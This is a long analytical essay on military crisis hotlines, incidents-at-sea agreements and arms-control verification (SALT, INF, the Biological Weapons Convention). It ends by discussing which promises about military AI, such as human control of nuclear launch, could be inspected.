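Governments have found it easier to announce missile launches than to report false alarms. The 1971 agreement required advance notice only if a missile would fly beyond national territory towards the other country. In 1988 the two sides extended this to every launch of a long-range land-based or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The U.S. Department of State presents the 1988 agreement as a way to reduce the risk that misinterpretation, miscalculation or accident will lead to war. A government loses little by announcing a launch, since the other side's satellites will probably detect it anyway, and the notice gives it some protection against a panicked response.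 Outsiders cannot see a false alarm inside a warning centre, so they learn of it only if the people it embarrasses decide to report it.

### How two navies learned to keep their distance

In the late 1960s American and Soviet ships followed each other closely, aircraft made threatening passes, and vessels sometimes collided. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Naval staffs then wrote the Incidents at Sea Agreement in only two nine-day sessions. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this speed to practical discussion away from political attention.

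The rules governed how captains and pilots behaved. A ship shadowing another had to keep a safe distance and stay out of the other side's formations. Crews could not simulate attacks, launch objects towards the other side's ships or shine lights at their bridges, and pilots could not perform aerobatics over the ships. Ships had to use recognised international signals when they manoeuvred close together, and the navies normally gave three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger shipping or aircraft. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to non-military ships. The agreement did not specify a minimum distance, so much still depended on a captain's judgement.

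If a captain thought the other side had broken a rule, his navy could complain through the naval attaché, the officer who represents a navy at an embassy. Delegations from the two navies then discussed the complaints at an annual meeting. In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States counted six violations in eight days against the USS *Harlan County*, which was watching a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. Two more incidents followed that month.

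The US Navy's chief considered postponing the annual meeting, due in Moscow that May. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the Soviets might call this a breach and demand to renegotiate the agreement. He added that the meeting was the proper place to complain about violations. His argument prevailed, as Winkler (2022) recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*. The Americans went to Moscow but declined the lavish entertainment outside the city, and their annoyed hosts repeatedly pointed out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

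The meetings changed behaviour on both sides. In 1983 John Lehman, the US navy secretary, said that when a pattern of Soviet harassment came up at a meeting, "those practices stopped". After the Soviets objected to how American aircraft approached their bombers, the Americans changed their procedures.

### How much credit the agreement deserves

Most accounts agree that incidents became less common. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) reports a substantial drop in the agreement's first decade. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Lehman said in 1985 that their frequency was "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Neither statement gives yearly figures, and both come from the American naval world, which had reason to be proud of the agreement.

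A fall in the number of dangerous encounters would not prove that the rules worked, because the number also depends on how often ships meet. Suppose Norran and Sund warships meet 1,000 times a year, and 50 of those encounters are dangerous. If they later meet only 400 times and 20 encounters are dangerous, the number of dangerous encounters has fallen by 60 per cent, but each meeting is as risky as before. If only eight of the 400 are dangerous, the rate has dropped from 5 per cent to 2 per cent, and the captains are probably behaving differently.

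The Hampton Roads Naval Museum's *What Prevented WWIII* (2018) notes that incidents between American and Soviet aircraft fell sharply once American reconnaissance satellites were working. The satellites reduced the need for dangerous flights near Soviet territory years before the naval agreement. Better relations in the early 1970s may also have made captains on both sides more careful.

But relations collapsed in the 1980s, and a more assertive American strategy brought the two navies into more contact. If the improvement had come only from détente or from fewer encounters at sea, dangerous behaviour should have returned on a large scale. Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, finds that the two forces stayed correct and professional, with small exceptions, and that the navies' own channels changed behaviour more successfully than conventional diplomacy. This finding and the specific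 practices Lehman described are good evidence that the agreement accounts for a substantial part of the improvement, though nobody can say how much.

The agreement worked less well where the two sides disagreed about the law. In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately rammed two American ones in the Black Sea. The Americans were asserting a right of passage through waters that Moscow claimed, and the agreement covered only the high seas. The two governments settled that legal question in a separate statement the following year. The rules also did not cover encounters between submerged submarines, because neither navy wanted to discuss where its submarines went. American and Russian submarines collided in 1992 and again in 1993.

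Other countries copied the agreement. Twelve NATO members, including the United States, signed one with the Soviet Union, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. The American and Russian navies still held their annual consultations in July 2019, five years after Russia annexed Crimea, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement*.

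### From missile notices to a cyber warning

By the 1980s Washington and Moscow had a hotline for leaders and a procedure for their navies, but no permanent office for routine nuclear messages. In 1987 they agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the State Department and one in the Soviet Defence Ministry. The centres' staff exchange standard notices around the clock, including the missile launch notices required from 1988. Because the centres leave negotiation to diplomats and leaders, they can send routine notices without anyone treating them as political signals.

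In 2013 the two governments extended the centres' work to cyber incidents, so that if one country saw an attack on its networks that seemed to come from the other, it could ask about it over a secure link already in use. The best-known test came on 31 October 2016, when President Obama sent Vladimir Putin a warning about Russian interference in the American election. War on the Rocks says the warning went over the leaders' hotline, but American press reports at the time said it went through the risk reduction centres.

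Whichever link carried it, the message accused Russia and threatened consequences, rather than clearing up an accident. Russia's reply was reportedly noncommittal. American officials saw no serious disruption of voting on election day, but Russian hackers had already stolen the emails that caused most of the damage. Nobody outside the Kremlin knows whether the hackers had planned anything more. The channel delivered the warning to people who could act on it, but it couldn't make Moscow admit what it had done. A victim of an AI-enabled intrusion should expect no more from such a channel if the other government was responsible.

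### Why Chinese officials didn't answer

In January 1998 the American and Chinese defence ministries agreed to set up a consultation mechanism on military safety at sea, as the Federation of American Scientists records. The agreement gave officers a regular forum but contained none of the detailed rules in the Soviet agreement. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing on the island. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, a retired admiral who knew many Chinese officers, spent hours trying to reach someone who would speak to him. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days.

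The United States responded partly by trying to improve communication with China. In 2008 the two countries agreed to set up a secure telephone link between their defence ministries. In 2014 they signed a memorandum on notifying each other of major military activities and another with rules for encounters at sea, which they extended to aircraft in 2015. The rules are voluntary and cover safe distances, radio calls and actions to avoid, such as simulated attacks.

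Hotlines and crisis agreements did not guarantee that the other side would answer. On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart. The telephone worked, but Beijing declined for political reasons, later saying that the shooting had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

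A hotline call can be risky for a Chinese officer because the armed forces answer to the Communist Party, and an officer who speaks before the leadership has settled its position may contradict it. Silence can also be useful to Beijing, because it denies Washington reassurance and makes American commanders more cautious. American officials tend to think communication is most necessary when relations are worst, whereas Beijing often treats it as something to offer after the other side's behaviour improves. In August 2022, for example, Beijing cancelled maritime safety meetings over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The United States, by contrast, kept its meeting with the Soviet navy after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

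Chinese officials also argue against crisis rules, comparing them to a seat belt for a speeding driver. They say that American ships and aircraft come close to China's coast, and that rules making these operations less dangerous will encourage more of them. At a security conference in Singapore in June 2023, the defence minister, Li Shangfu, said the best way to avoid accidents was for foreign forces to stay away from other countries' waters and airspace.

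This reasoning holds only if the United States responds to safety rules by flying more. Suppose an American surveillance flight has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a collision, and there are 1,000 flights a year. China can expect one collision a year. If new rules halve the risk per flight and the United States doubles its flights, China can still expect one collision a year, but it faces twice as much surveillance. If the United States would fly 1,000 missions either way, because its intelligence agencies need that many, the rules prevent an average of one collision every two years, and China loses only some leverage. There is little public evidence that earlier rules caused the United States to increase its patrols.

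Some Americans oppose signing a version of the Soviet agreement with China because the two countries interpret the law of the sea differently. UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* argues that their readings are "diametrically opposed". China claims the right to restrict foreign military surveillance in its exclusive economic zone, which extends 200 nautical miles from its coast, and the United States rejects that claim. The dispute helps to explain why five Chinese ships harassed the USNS *Impeccable*, an American sonar surveillance ship, about 75 miles from Hainan in March 2009. According to Fox News' *Team Obama should take the Reagan approach to rising tensions*, one of them passed within 100 yards of the *Impeccable* and forced it to manoeuvre to avoid a collision.

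Another part of the same argument against an agreement was that China's navy lacked global reach and should not receive the status that the Soviet navy had. That part is outdated, since China now has the world's largest navy by number of ships and sends it well beyond its own coast. This should make rules more attractive to Beijing. Soviet admirals accepted limits on harassment partly because their own ships were vulnerable to it, and Chinese ships operating near Guam or Alaska will increasingly be vulnerable too.

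### What held between India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have fought repeatedly since they agreed their first nuclear safeguards, which makes them a harder test of such agreements than the Cold War. An agreement signed in 1988 bars each from attacking the other's nuclear installations and requires them to exchange lists of those sites every 1 January, which they have done since 1992. Neither side verifies the other's list, but each has a strong interest in naming any site it wants to protect. Since 2005 they have also promised at least three days' notice of ballistic missile tests.

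These rules did not cover an accident in March 2022, when India launched an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile during maintenance and it crashed in Pakistan without killing anyone. The 2005 agreement covers only tests of ballistic missiles. The two armies' operations chiefs have a hotline, which their staffs use every week, but Pakistan complained that India had not used it to give a warning. India publicly acknowledged the accident two days later and blamed a technical malfunction. Pakistan did not retaliate, perhaps because it was a single missile in a calm period. A rule written for particular weapons might also fail to cover a drone whose software sent it across a border.

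In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for four days with aircraft, missiles and drones, after militants killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. No public evidence shows that either country attacked a listed nuclear site, and the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no radiation release from any nuclear facility in Pakistan. On 10 May their military operations chiefs spoke on the hotline and agreed to stop firing that afternoon. The governments exchanged their lists of nuclear sites as usual the following January.

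It is hard to know how much the agreements contributed. Neither country had much to gain from spreading radioactive material across a shared region, so both might have spared the reactors without an agreement. India says that direct military contact ended the fighting, while President Trump said that American mediation did. The telephone line at least gave the two armies a quick way to turn a political decision into orders. It had not prevented the Indian strikes or the Pakistani response, and the notice rule did not apply to weapons fired in combat.

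### Who has to pick up the phone

The hotline between the Indian and Pakistani operations chiefs was useful on 10 May because both men could pass orders to their forces. The finance and trade officials who lead the American-Chinese AI dialogue lack that authority, so even if they were well informed, they could explain an incident but not stop the next one.

Regular use of a hotline helps operators find faults well before a crisis. Operators of the Moscow hotline tested it every hour, often by sending sports results or passages from literature. Routine notices also show each side what is normal, so a sudden silence may serve as a warning. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) therefore argues that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly. A weekly test message would be a simple start and would reveal no military secrets.

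People also send notices more reliably when the trigger is unambiguous. "A missile will leave this site on Thursday" is easier to apply than "an incident that could create a risk of nuclear war", especially for a junior officer who must justify the decision. The broad trigger is still worth having because no list will include every dangerous accident, but the events of 1979 and 1983 suggest that governments will rarely use it.

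The naval agreement survived partly because naval officers ran it, but in 1980 the admirals themselves considered postponing the meeting, and a legal adviser persuaded the Pentagon to keep it. Besides the officers' shared interest in avoiding collisions, a fixed meeting date and a complaints procedure protected the agreement. Without them, the two sides would have had to decide after each quarrel whether to meet.

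### An Incidents at Sea agreement for machines

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for CNAS, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents between autonomous military systems, modelled on the naval one. It would set expectations for how drones, uncrewed ships and similar machines behave when they meet another country's forces. Their other suggestions included marking autonomous systems and keeping them out of certain areas.

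The naval model fits these machines fairly well, because both sides will meet them often and can see what they do. Sund could tell whether a patrol drone had kept its distance from a ferry without inspecting Norra's software. An annual meeting could compare video and sensor records, and a correction might spread much faster than in the 1970s, when a navy had to instruct hundreds of captains to stop a bad habit. Norra could change the behaviour of its whole drone fleet with one software update, although a faulty update could make every drone dangerous just as quickly.

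Some of the old rules would need rewriting for uncrewed craft. A pilot can follow an instruction to use the "greatest caution and prudence", but an engineer needs a distance, a speed and a rule for what the machine should do when it loses contact with its operator. Signals also need a recipient, so if a Sund captain warns off an uncrewed boat by radio, either someone in Norra has to hear him or the boat has to recognise the warning and respond predictably.

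Commanders may also be more willing to harass a vehicle with nobody aboard, and its owner may be less likely to retaliate. In December 2016 a Chinese naval vessel seized an American underwater drone near the Philippines and returned it five days later. In March 2023 a Russian fighter hit the propeller of an American surveillance drone over the Black Sea, and the drone crashed. The American and Russian defence ministers spoke the next day, despite the war in Ukraine. An agreement would need to specify whether interfering with an uncrewed vehicle counts as interfering with a ship, and how the owner gets it back.

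The model is a poor fit for AI agents that break into computer networks. Warships meet in the open, under legal rules that both navies knew long before 1972, but governments spy on each other's networks in secret and don't want to agree on limits. An agent also doesn't show which country sent it. For these cases the 1971 agreement is a better starting point, particularly its clause on interference with warning systems and their communications. The United States and China could adopt a similar clause that names a few kinds of network, such as those that carry missile warnings, and requires a call about any unexplained intrusion into them, whether or not AI was involved.

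Notices of large exercises with autonomous weapons would be easier to arrange. If Norra planned to fly 300 drones near Sund, it could announce the date and area three days ahead, as India and Pakistan do for missile tests. The notice would reveal little, because Sund would see the drones anyway. Sund would keep watching, since a notice could be a cover for a real attack.

Beijing could repeat its seat-belt objection that rules making encounters with American drones safer might bring more of them to China's coast. That fear is reasonable because drones are cheap. But China is also building large numbers of them, and its neighbours and the US navy will want the same protection. The 2014 US-China rules for encounters provide for an annual assessment within the maritime consultations, so naval officers could add uncrewed vessels to the agenda before the two presidents agree on a definition of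 AI.

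## How did arms control treaties check that promises were kept?

Sund can see whether a Norran drone keeps its distance from a ferry, but it cannot see from outside how many warheads a missile carries or what a laboratory is growing. The American and Soviet agreements of the 1970s dealt with this problem by limiting objects that satellites could count. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, inspectors visited missile bases and factories. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 did not provide for inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a huge scale. Checking worked best when the parties could inspect something visible that reliably indicated what worried them, without learning much else.

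### Counting launchers from space

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between Washington and Moscow produced an interim agreement on offensive weapons in 1972 and a full treaty in 1979. Each side feared the other's warheads, but the negotiators limited launchers, meaning silos in the ground and tubes in submarines, because launchers are much harder to hide. A warhead is small enough to keep in a bunker, and even a missile fits in a warehouse. A silo takes months to dig, and satellites can photograph the work.

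The encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties* notes that the 1972 agreement did not restrict missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target, which the United States had just developed. A country with 1,000 single-warhead missiles could replace them with three-warhead ones and have 3,000 warheads without building a new silo, and both the American and Soviet arsenals kept growing.

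SALT II, which Presidents Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979, allowed each side 2,400 strategic weapons, mainly launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981 (American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*). No more than 1,200 could be multiple-warhead missiles or launchers for them. But a satellite cannot see under a missile's nose cone, and in November 1975 the *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, 1975) still listed the verification of multiple warheads as unresolved.

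The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to count missiles by how each type had been tested. A government has to fly a new missile several times before it can rely on it, and the other side's radars can watch the warheads separate. If either country had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them, even if it held only one. The same rule applied to launchers. The Soviet Union had to count some silos in Ukraine as launchers for multiple-warhead missiles because they looked like such launchers, although the missiles inside had single warheads.

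The START treaty of 1991 applied the idea to warhead numbers. Under the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty*, each missile of a new type counts as carrying the most warheads its owner has tested on that type. Suppose Norra tests a missile with six warheads and then deploys 200 of them with one warhead each. It has deployed 200 warheads but must count 1,200. This simple rule puts Norra at a disadvantage, but Sund does not have to trust Norra's word that the other 1,000 warheads are not on the missiles.

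Each side used its own satellites, radars and other sensors, which diplomats call national technical means, to check that the other was complying with SALT II. Neither had to let foreigners into its bases. Both promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or deliberately conceal weapons, but they could keep their existing construction practices. A shipyard that already had a roof, for example, did not have to remove it. A joint commission discussed anything ambiguous.

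The method works only if the country that owns the weapons doesn't hide the sign the other country looks for. In 1984 the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of encrypting the radio signals from its missile tests, which made the signals harder to interpret. The US Senate never approved SALT II, but both countries broadly observed its limits until the United States deliberately exceeded one in 1986.

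### Inspectors at the factory gate

The INF Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Satellites alone could not verify the ban, because many of the missiles were on launchers that could move at night. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes how the two sides came to accept inspections. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials then realised they could not accept their own proposal, since Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. In the second round of talks, the two governments settled for inspections at a limited list of sites.

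Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged lists of their missiles and sites, and inspectors visited the sites in 1988 to check the lists. Other teams watched the missiles being cut up, burned or blown up. Each side could also make short-notice visits to listed sites, up to 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and ten a year for the last five, or 185 in all.

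From July 1988, up to 30 inspectors lived outside a missile plant in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, and checked vehicles as they left. Votkinsk was harder to monitor because it still made a permitted long-range missile, part of which resembled the banned SS-20. According to Coe and Vaynman, the Americans devised a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing technical details of the permitted ones.

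By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. The Federation of American Scientists records that the Soviet total included 654 SS-20s. It also records that the United States sent 129 inspection teams to watch eliminations in the first three years, while 64 American escort teams accompanied Soviet inspectors. But the treaty let both governments keep the warheads and use them on other weapons.

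A complete ban makes inspection simpler, because finding a single banned missile proves a violation and inspectors don't have to count. But it also makes a few hidden missiles more valuable to a country that cheats, since the other side has none.

Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, but its ban on missiles continued. In 2013 the Obama administration began complaining to Russia about a new ground-launched cruise missile, which Washington later identified as the 9M729. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* reports that Russia repeatedly denied any violation, and that in October 2016 the United States called a meeting of the commission that handled the treaty's disputes.

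The dispute was about the missile's range, which cannot be determined by looking at it. American intelligence officials said in 2018 that Russia had tested the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for weapons meant for ships or aircraft, and over shorter distances from a mobile one. They believed the two kinds of test together had allowed Russia to develop a banned weapon. In January 2019 Russia showed the missile's canister to foreign officers and said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres. American officials did not attend, because seeing the canister could not establish the range. The United States left the treaty that August.

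More inspections might have strengthened the American case against the 9M729, but the factory-gate teams had watched Votkinsk, and a different company developed the missile. American intelligence evidently detected it without them. Washington lacked evidence it could show in public without exposing its sources, and it had no way to make Russia give the missile up. China gave Washington another reason to leave the treaty, because it had never joined and was free to build missiles of the same range.

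### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. A government that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after signing, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its secret weapons programme, partly hidden behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

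In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth but could not prove it. Other countries learned the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

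In 1995, governments began negotiating an inspection protocol that would have required countries to declare certain laboratories, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected violations. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said no changes could save it. The talks ended on 18 August without even an agreed final report (Rissanen, 2001, *A Turning Point to Nowhere?*).

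USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) explains the American objections to the protocol. Chemical weapons need special ingredients that relatively few plants make, and those plants are recognisable because the ingredients are toxic and corrosive. But almost any sizeable biological facility could do weapons work. Mahley estimated that the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant sites. Inspectors could visit only a few of them, would probably find nothing useful even at a site that was doing weapons work, and might learn trade secrets or details of American defences against germ weapons.

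If an imaginary country had 10,000 biological laboratories, ten of which made weapons, inspectors who visited 100 at random each year would have about a 10 per cent chance of entering one of the ten. If they recognised weapons work only half the time, their chance of catching the country would fall to about 5 per cent. At Votkinsk, by contrast, anything large enough to contain a banned missile had to leave through a gate with inspectors outside.

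Inspectors do not have to choose sites at random, and a biological weapons programme as large as the Soviet one is hard to disguise completely. When American and British experts visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991, they saw equipment that made little sense for civilian research, including a chamber for testing aerosols with explosives. James Leonard, a former US ambassador for disarmament, told Congress in July 2001 that the proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention had clear imperfections but would still improve American security, according to USINFO.

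The United States had feared exposing its secrets since before the draft was written. Coe and Vaynman quote Leitenberg and Zilinskas, historians of the Soviet programme, who write that in 1991 Washington passed up the chance of routine inspections in Russia primarily to protect its own biodefence work. The United States had just learned of the largest known violation of the convention, but it still preferred not to open its own laboratories. Some other governments also made agreement harder by seeking an end to export controls on biological technology, which Washington would not accept.

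### When openness helps an attacker

Coe and Vaynman think this kind of choice explains why arms control is so rare. In their account, a government refuses to let inspectors go everywhere because they would also learn how to defeat it. The usual explanation is that governments fear secret cheating, but Coe and Vaynman reply that unrestricted inspections would remove that fear and often save the government a lot of money.

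Weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s also risked exposing how Saddam Hussein was protected. Inspectors needed to enter his palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work. But he also lived there, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The office that concealed his weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

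Their mathematical model has two conditions, which a simpler calculation can illustrate. Suppose that Sund has promised not to build a banned missile. Successful cheating would bring it a gain worth 10, while getting caught would cost it 20. If *p* is the probability that Norra detects cheating, Sund will keep its promise as long as

20*p* ≥ 10(1 − *p*), or *p* ≥ 1/3.

Norra must therefore have at least a 33 per cent chance of catching Sund cheating. This is the transparency requirement. To raise the chance, Sund has to open more bases, and Norra learns something about Sund's permitted weapons from each one. Suppose that once the chance reaches 50 per cent, Norra knows so much that it would rather attack than keep the deal. The security requirement is that openness stay below this point, so any level that gives Norra a chance between 33 and 50 per cent will work. But if the banned missiles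 share bases with Sund's most sensitive forces, Norra may prefer to attack once the chance reaches only 25 per cent. No level of openness then satisfies both countries, even if both want a deal.

A government doesn't need inspections if its own satellites and spies can detect enough cheating, and Coe and Vaynman expect most agreements to work this way. Between the world wars, naval powers limited battleships without inspections because nobody could build one unnoticed. They failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain opposed these partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had.

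### When military and civilian technology look alike

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have since studied which technologies make the problem worse. They rated 24 kinds of weapons technology on how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and on how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Wide use matters because an inspector who studies a widely used technology will learn about much besides the banned weapon.

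| | Few uses, so inspection reveals little else | Many uses, so inspection reveals a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: the best prospects | Warships and INF missiles: limits are possible with restricted inspections or none |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: limits are possible with intrusive inspections | Modern biotechnology, drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

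Both theories can account for SALT. In 1964 the two powers failed to agree on a freeze of missiles and bombers, which the United States wanted to check with inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute SALT's later success to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point out that American intelligence could already find the main Soviet space-launch sites in 1962 but could not tell the space programme from the military one, because both used the same rockets and launch facilities. By the early 1970s the military missiles stood in silos, while larger space rockets flew from well-known open pads. Better satellites and this clearer separation probably both helped, as did the change in the balance of forces. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union far behind, but by 1972 it had caught up in launchers.

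The INF Treaty fits Coe and Vaynman's argument well, since the missiles were much the same in 1983 and 1987 but the inspection plan had changed. But Mikhail Gorbachev had also come to power in between, and his Politburo decided that the generals' secrecy protected waste and incompetence more than military strength. This may have been a new estimate of how dangerous inspections were, or simply a change in politics. If any such change of mind counts as evidence that inspections had become safer, the argument is difficult to prove wrong.

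The biological convention is the hardest case to explain. Vaynman and Volpe's table correctly predicts that governments would fail to agree on inspections, but it also suggests that they would not have agreed on a treaty at all. They probably signed because many of them thought germ weapons had little military value, and the United States had already given up its own. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, they judged the temptation to cheat low enough that ordinary intelligence-gathering would suffice. The Soviet germ weapons programme showed that they were badly wrong.

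Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that the obstacle is conflicting aims rather than a lack of information. In his view, meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia want to overturn the stability that the United States wants to preserve. Soviet leaders also shared few American aims in 1972, yet they accepted limits that satellites could check. His argument better explains the end of the INF Treaty, since Russia kept the disputed missile even after the United States had detected it.

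### An instrument that answers only yes or no

Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that information useful for monitoring an agreement can also give the other side a military advantage. Better sensors will therefore not necessarily make agreements easier. For this reason, researchers who study nuclear warheads have tried to build instruments that reveal less.

Suppose Norra agrees to dismantle 100 warheads and shows Sund's inspectors 100 sealed containers. The inspectors need to know that each holds a real warhead, but a detailed measurement of its radiation could reveal how Norra builds them. In 1989 American and Soviet scientists measured a warhead on a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea and identified the uranium and plutonium inside. Engineers have since protected such details by placing a computer between the detector and the inspector. It compares the measurement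 with agreed values and shows the inspector only a green or red light.

Each side then has to trust the computer. Norra may fear that it secretly stores the data, while Sund may fear that Norra has rigged it to show green every time. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such equipment from 1996 to 2002 but never put it into regular use.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to check that a warhead is genuine without recording its secret design. An inspector sends neutrons through the warhead into detectors that count them. If a genuine warhead would let 300 neutrons reach one detector and 450 reach another, the country that owns it secretly loads 700 counts into the first detector beforehand and 550 into the second. With a genuine warhead, every detector then ends at about 1,000, and the inspector learns nothing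 about the warhead's shape. A fake would produce uneven totals.

Norra could try to load the detectors to suit a fake, so it has to prepare two sets, and Sund's inspectors choose at random which to use on the container and which on a reference warhead known to be real. If Norra has prepared one set for a fake, it has a 50 per cent chance of escaping detection in one round and less than a 0.1 per cent chance after ten. In 2016 researchers showed that the comparison worked on arrangements of metal cubes, but no treaty has used it.

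The method also needs a reference warhead that inspectors know is genuine. They could take one from an active-duty missile of their choice, since Norra would be unlikely to rely on fake warheads to deter an attack. Inspectors could then confirm that all 100 warheads were genuine without learning how Norra builds them, but they would still not know whether Norra had hidden another 20.

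## Which promises about military AI could be checked?

Inspectors are best equipped to check limits on the very large training runs used to build new AI models, because these runs need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. They are much less able to check the promises that American and Chinese leaders have reportedly made to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons and major military operations, because those promises concern secret software and the judgement of individual officers. Some may still be worth making, since a government can have its own reasons to keep a promise that nobody can check.

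### Why AI is harder to inspect than missiles

Arms control inspectors relied on physical measurements, such as satellite photographs, that experts could compare with objective standards. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no equivalent measurement exists for AI. Researchers can partly trace how a model reaches its answers, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

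Software is also easy to copy. If Norra promised to destroy a targeting program, it could delete the program in front of Sund's inspectors and keep a copy on a drive elsewhere. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early proposal for monitoring AI training, Shavit (2023) concedes that anyone who has a model's weights can copy them undetectably.

The same model can serve civilian and military ends, such as summarising hospital records and summarising intercepted messages. Shavit notes that training a harmful model takes the same hardware as training a useful one. Weapons can also look alike. Two armed drones may have the same airframe, camera and radio, and differ only in a setting that makes one wait for an operator's approval before it attacks. Norra could change that setting in minutes.

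*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews two ways around these problems. Engineers could design permitted and banned systems so that inspectors can tell them apart, or inspectors could focus on hardware, mainly chips, which are harder to copy and hide than software.

The usual method of inspecting a random sample of sites shows why the problem matters. Suppose Norra declares 200 military computing sites, promises that none of them runs software that can order an attack by itself, and breaks the promise at ten. Sund inspects 20 sites at random. The chance that all ten offending sites escape inspection is

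(180/200) × (179/199) × … × (171/191) ≈ 34 per cent.

Sund therefore has about a 66 per cent chance of visiting at least one of them. With 40 inspections, the chance would be about 90 per cent.

This assumes that an inspector who visits an offending site will find the breach. But an operator can replace a program in ten minutes. If Norra gets a day's notice and restores the permitted software at nine of the ten offending sites, Sund's chance of finding a breach with 20 inspections falls to 10 per cent. If Norra restores it at all ten, Sund will find nothing even if it inspects all 200 sites. Sund therefore needs evidence that remains after the software is replaced, such as a record that the operator cannot rewrite or sensor readings taken while the banned program was running.

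### No AI decision on nuclear use

The last step before a launch would be the easiest to inspect. Norra might let Sund's engineers into an underground launch centre to trace the wiring from the crew's keys to the missile and confirm that no computer can close the circuit by itself. A tamper-evident seal would make later changes easier to detect.

The engineers would learn that a person has to act at that launch centre, but not why the person acts. If software sent the crew a false presidential order, they would turn their keys and the wiring would look normal. To rule this out, Sund would have to inspect the network that creates and authenticates orders, and would then learn a good deal about how to block or forge them. No nuclear power is likely to allow that. Inspectors also could not visit submarines on patrol, and Norra could build an automatic system at a place it never showed them.

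Interviewing the crews would be simpler. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper about large-scale computing, recommends interviews and whistleblower programmes partly because they need little new technology. But a missile officer who answered a foreign inspector honestly might be charged with treason. Inspectors could be fairly sure about the equipment they examined and still have very little confidence that the promise as a whole was being kept.

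### Human approval of major operations

For conventional operations, Sund might check records afterwards. Norra's command system could log every approval with the officer's name, the time, the target and the information on the screen. At midnight Norra would send Sund a hash of each entry, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from the entry's contents. Changing even one letter of an entry would change its hash, and Sund could not reconstruct the entry from a well-designed hash.

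If a Norran missile hit a ferry the next morning, Sund could later ask for the entry that approved the attack. If the entry matched its hash, Sund would know that Norra had not rewritten it since sending the hash. Sund could choose which attacks to ask about, and a missing entry would arouse suspicion. Several entries together might also reveal careless approval, such as an officer approving 1,000 targets in five and a half hours, an average of 20 seconds each.

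But a hash shows only that a record has not changed, not that it was true to begin with. Norra's software could order an attack and enter an officer's name a second later. An officer could also approve every attack without reading the details, slowly enough to look as if he had. Opening even one entry might reveal how Norra finds its targets, so Norra would probably refuse during the fighting. The method would be most useful after a peacetime accident, when Norra wanted to prove its innocence.

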